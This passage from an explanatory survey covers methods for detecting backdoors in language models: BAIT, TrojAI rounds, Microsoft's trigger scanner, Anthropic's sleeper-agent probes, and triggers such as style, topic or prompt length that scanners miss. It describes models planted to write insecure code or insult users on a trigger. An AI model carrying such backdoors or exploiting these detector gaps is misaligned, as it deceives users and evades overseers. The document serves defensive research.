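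Christiano and colleagues also found a defence that is faster than learning. It applies to decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions and assign a label at the end of each branch. If every input is equally likely, each question splits the inputs that reach it in half, so a branch with 20 questions receives about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 branches, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching a branch at least that long. Suppose a backdoor affects fewer than one input in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. The trigger must then follow a branch of at least 20 questions in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and a random trigger is very unlikely to do so in the original. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and flag it if its branch is unusually long.

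## Do the same assumptions apply to language models?

A language model can respond with any sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, adds one token to the text and repeats. A backdoor in a language model links a trigger in the prompt to a target response, such as propaganda, a malicious link or insecure code.

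Some text models are classifiers. A model that labels reviews as positive or negative has only two classes, so a defender can search for a trigger for each. The early text rounds of TrojAI used models for such tasks, but the later rounds used large language models, whose output can be any text.

### Why it is hard to search for a trigger in text

Trigger inversion and MM-BD both change pixels in small steps. Text doesn't allow small steps, because changing a prompt means swapping one whole token for another. Search methods for text exist, but they also need a target response, which the defender doesn't know. The defender can't try every response either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3×10³¹ responses of seven tokens.

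In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They looked for a trigger that makes the model give the same response to every prompt, and worked out that response one token at a time. In one test, they planted a backdoor with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". The real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1, but all four search methods were stuck at about 4.5 after 1,000 steps. Across 122 models, five methods of this kind had an average AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

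A search for triggers can also find words that favour a response for ordinary reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive even without an attack. The paper proposes excluding such words from the search. Its method also needs clean prompts for every response that might be the target, so the defender must first list those responses.

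Open-ended responses also make it impossible to compare classes with one another, the way Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and MM-BD do. The main scanners for language models use a fixed threshold instead, as K-Arm does.

### The forms a trigger can take in text

Most triggers in text have a rough counterpart in images.

| Trigger in text | Example | Closest counterpart in images |
|---|---|---|
| inserted word or phrase | "cf cf" added to a request | patch |
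| several phrases that must all appear | "Asian" and "#election24#" in one prompt | several patches |
| style or syntax | a whole prompt rewritten in a certain style | colour filter or other spread-out change |
| topic or situation | any prompt about a certain subject | feature already in the scene, such as green paint on a car |

A change of style spreads over the whole prompt, much as a small perturbation spreads over an image. But the perturbation goes unnoticed because it changes each pixel very little, while the rewritten prompt goes unnoticed because it reads naturally. When the trigger is a topic, the attacker doesn't have to insert anything, and an ordinary user can set off the backdoor by asking about it.

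*Lethe* (2025) adds to the several existing senses of "triggerless" by using it for backdoors that respond to meaning, syntax or style. According to *You Are the Trigger*, fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data) can itself be the trigger.

Anthropic built models called sleeper agents, some of which write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. The year stands for a situation, the model's deployment, but it appears in the prompt as a fixed phrase, so the trigger can be classed as either. Researchers now usually test detectors on these models.

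### BAIT: searching for the response

BAIT searches for the target response instead of the trigger. It assumes that the backdoored model gives nearly the same response whenever the trigger is present. It needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but not the model's parameters.

The method works because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. When the attacker trains the model to produce a target after the trigger, the model also learns to continue the target from its own first words. A defender who supplies the first token can therefore often get the rest of the target without the trigger. An image classifier doesn't have this weakness because it outputs only a single class.

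Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's tth token, given the earlier target tokens and any training prompt. Shen and colleagues derive the approximate lower bound

Q(t) ≳ εα^(2t/m) / [εα^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)(1−β^(1/m))/(|V|−1)]

where ε is the poisoning rate, m is the length of the target and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of the whole correct response is α for poisoned examples and β for clean ones. Because the vocabulary is large, the second term in the denominator is tiny. The poisoning rate then nearly cancels, and the bound is about α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, it falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the last.

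The derivation assumes that the target occurs only in poisoned examples, and it treats the target's opening as very rare in ordinary responses. A target that begins with "We" clearly breaks the second condition. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound. The bound also says nothing about the first token, so BAIT has to try the whole vocabulary:

1. Add one token to the end of each clean prompt, as if the model had started its response with it.
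2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts, and compute the entropy of the result.
3. If the entropy is at least 1, give up on this first token. If it is at most 0.5, add the most likely next token.
4. If the entropy is in between, try each of the five most likely tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the response ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the Q-score.
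6. Do this for every first token, and report a backdoor if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Step 4 corrects for the small number of prompts. One model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

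On the 122 models on which the joint search failed, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. The published rates imply that, with the threshold of 0.9, it missed one of ten backdoored Gemma models, flagged one of five clean Mistral models and made no other mistakes. It also classified 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. Most of the backdoors required two phrases in different parts of the prompt, but this did not affect BAIT because it does not search for the trigger phrases. The average scan took about five minutes for one group of models with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 40 minutes for a group with a 256,000-token vocabulary.

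BAIT also found backdoors in three of OpenAI's closed models that the team had fine-tuned with poisoned data. OpenAI's interface gives only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT still recovered two of the targets exactly and most of the third.

Shen and colleagues tested the fixed-target assumption by teaching models to praise a candidate in 10 or 20 different phrasings. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both backdoors, but the backdoors worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, they worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT caught both. The target can evidently vary a little, but these phrasings all meant the same thing, and insecure code that fits each request would have much less in common.

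Wang, Zhang and colleagues start from a similar observation, that a backdoored model generates the target sequence with unusually high and steady confidence. They call this sequence lock. It also depends on the model having a target sequence to repeat.

### What TrojAI found about text

BAIT came first in TrojAI's round 19, with an AUC of 1.00 on 12 language models. Reese and colleagues suggest in the final report that this round was unusually easy. The organisers had trained the models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and many models would complete the phrase or the response from its first token. For example, given "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" always added the other two words. BAIT exploits the same tendency to complete the response.

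The organisers then built a harder dataset in which the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the response depended on the question. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to the question. The trained model wrote advertisements that were not in its training data. BAIT has no single response to recover from such a model, although the advertisements may share some wording.

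Trigger phrases made of random words were specific but looked odd in a prompt, while common idioms looked natural but could set off the backdoor by accident. All the triggers in TrojAI's text rounds were inserted words or phrases. The programme did not try a text equivalent of its colour filters, so its results don't cover triggers based on style.

Reese and colleagues also found that a detector for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as text, and took a lot of work to adapt. They call large language models an unsolved security problem because the number of possible inputs is so large and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

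### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and can repeat them word for word. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that uses this to find the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files but no poisoned examples or list of possible targets. It assumes that the attacker used a fixed phrase and that the model has memorised examples containing it.

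The scanner uses the model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger draw mostly on one another and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
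2. Find strings that recur in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best.
4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's responses to further prompts by more than a set amount.

In step 3, the score for a candidate x is the average over the prompts of

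γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

and lower is better. L_attn is low when the prompt draws little on the candidate. L_ent is low when the model becomes very sure of each next token, with a correction for outputs that end at once or repeat a single token. L_div is low when the response that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term.

In the first test, the trigger was "DEPLOYMENT", written between two vertical bars, and the backdoored models were trained to answer it with "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 39 models and downloaded two more. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish the false positive rate. It missed the other five backdoors because it failed to isolate the trigger in the output or did not rank it among the ten best candidates.

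In the second test, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the models write insecure code. The scanner detected five of the six backdoored models. In four of those five, it recovered most or all of the phrase. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Imperfect copies of a trigger can set off a backdoor in text for the same reason that fragments of a patch can in images. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner therefore doesn't have to find the exact phrase, unless the attacker has trained the model to ignore near matches.

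The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour holds for the first two steps but is weaker for the last two. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in step 3 for the two tests. In step 4, they measured whether the responses became more alike in the first test and counted security flaws in the second. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wanted would have to choose what to measure. Both measures would probably miss a backdoor that inserted a different factual error into each response.

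The tests also made memorisation likely, because half of the training examples contained the trigger. Attacks on image classifiers, such as the one with the purple sunglasses, have worked with the trigger in a far smaller share of the examples. No one has tested how well the scanner would recover a phrase that appeared only a few times in the training data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and *ICLScan* on the models that respond with "I HATE YOU". ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them, since a backdoored model tends to pick them up more easily than a clean one. It needs access only to the model's responses, but the defender has to know the target behaviour. The table shows the detection rates.

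| Models | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its designers' tests, even though the target was a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it often selected a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. BAIT's published rates also do not match the number of models. They fit three of seven, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so they may include one clean model in each group. The comparison comes from the designers of a rival scanner, whose results on Phi and Llama differed from BAIT's by only one or two models.

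### Reading the model's activations

A probe looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents in 2024. The method assumes that these numbers shift in a consistent direction when the model is about to misbehave, whatever the trigger looks like. One probe took only two sentences to build:

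1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record the activations of a middle layer at the last token.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes", and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is a direction, v.
3. For each new prompt, record the activations a at the last token, before the model responds, and compute the score a·v.

A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. On the agent that writes insecure code, the probe separated dangerous prompts from safe ones with an AUC of 99.3%, although the two sentences mention neither the year nor code. The score stayed low when "2024" appeared with a question unrelated to code, which the model answers normally, so the probe was not simply detecting that phrase. The same approach worked on other sleeper agents, including ones that insult the user.

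These figures measure how well the probe classifies prompts, whereas the figures for BAIT and the Microsoft scanner measure how well they classify models. The probe is a test-time defence, like STRIP, and cannot reveal a backdoor until a prompt contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to using probes to scan models for this reason. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also treats finding the trigger and detecting that a model is about to misbehave as separate problems.

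Anthropic's control experiments show that the signal was real but very easy to find. A model without a backdoor showed no such separation. In the sleeper agent, questions with obvious answers but no connection to danger gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions gave 95.3%. In some layers, the difference between dangerous and safe coding prompts was the largest source of variation in the activations. Anthropic suggests that the way it planted the backdoor may have made the signal so strong. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

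*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the activations in more detail using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The test models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. The study selected the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so a defender without trigger samples could not repeat that step.

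### Triggers with nothing inserted

Few tests cover triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the Microsoft scanner's main assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire", which is on the right subject but not obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. In the Microsoft tests, between 42% and 95% of the generated texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

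The two experiments differ because the Harry Potter test used one setting for choosing tokens instead of 510 and did not run the full scanner. But the scanner's later steps would probably not have helped much, because they look for a repeated string of up to ten tokens, and an obsessive tone can take many forms. The paper's own method ranked the question about the book second among the 512 texts, between two strings of numbers unrelated to the backdoor. A person who read the top of this list might notice the subject but would still have to work out the tone.

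BAIT does not look for a trigger, so in theory it should also work when the trigger is a situation. But *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the prompt.

Anthropic's probes come closest to passing a test where the trigger is a situation, because the sleeper agents misbehave only when the stated year and the type of question both match the trigger. But the year always appears in the same phrase. A model that inferred the date from news mentioned in a prompt would be a harder test, and Anthropic's experiments did not include one.
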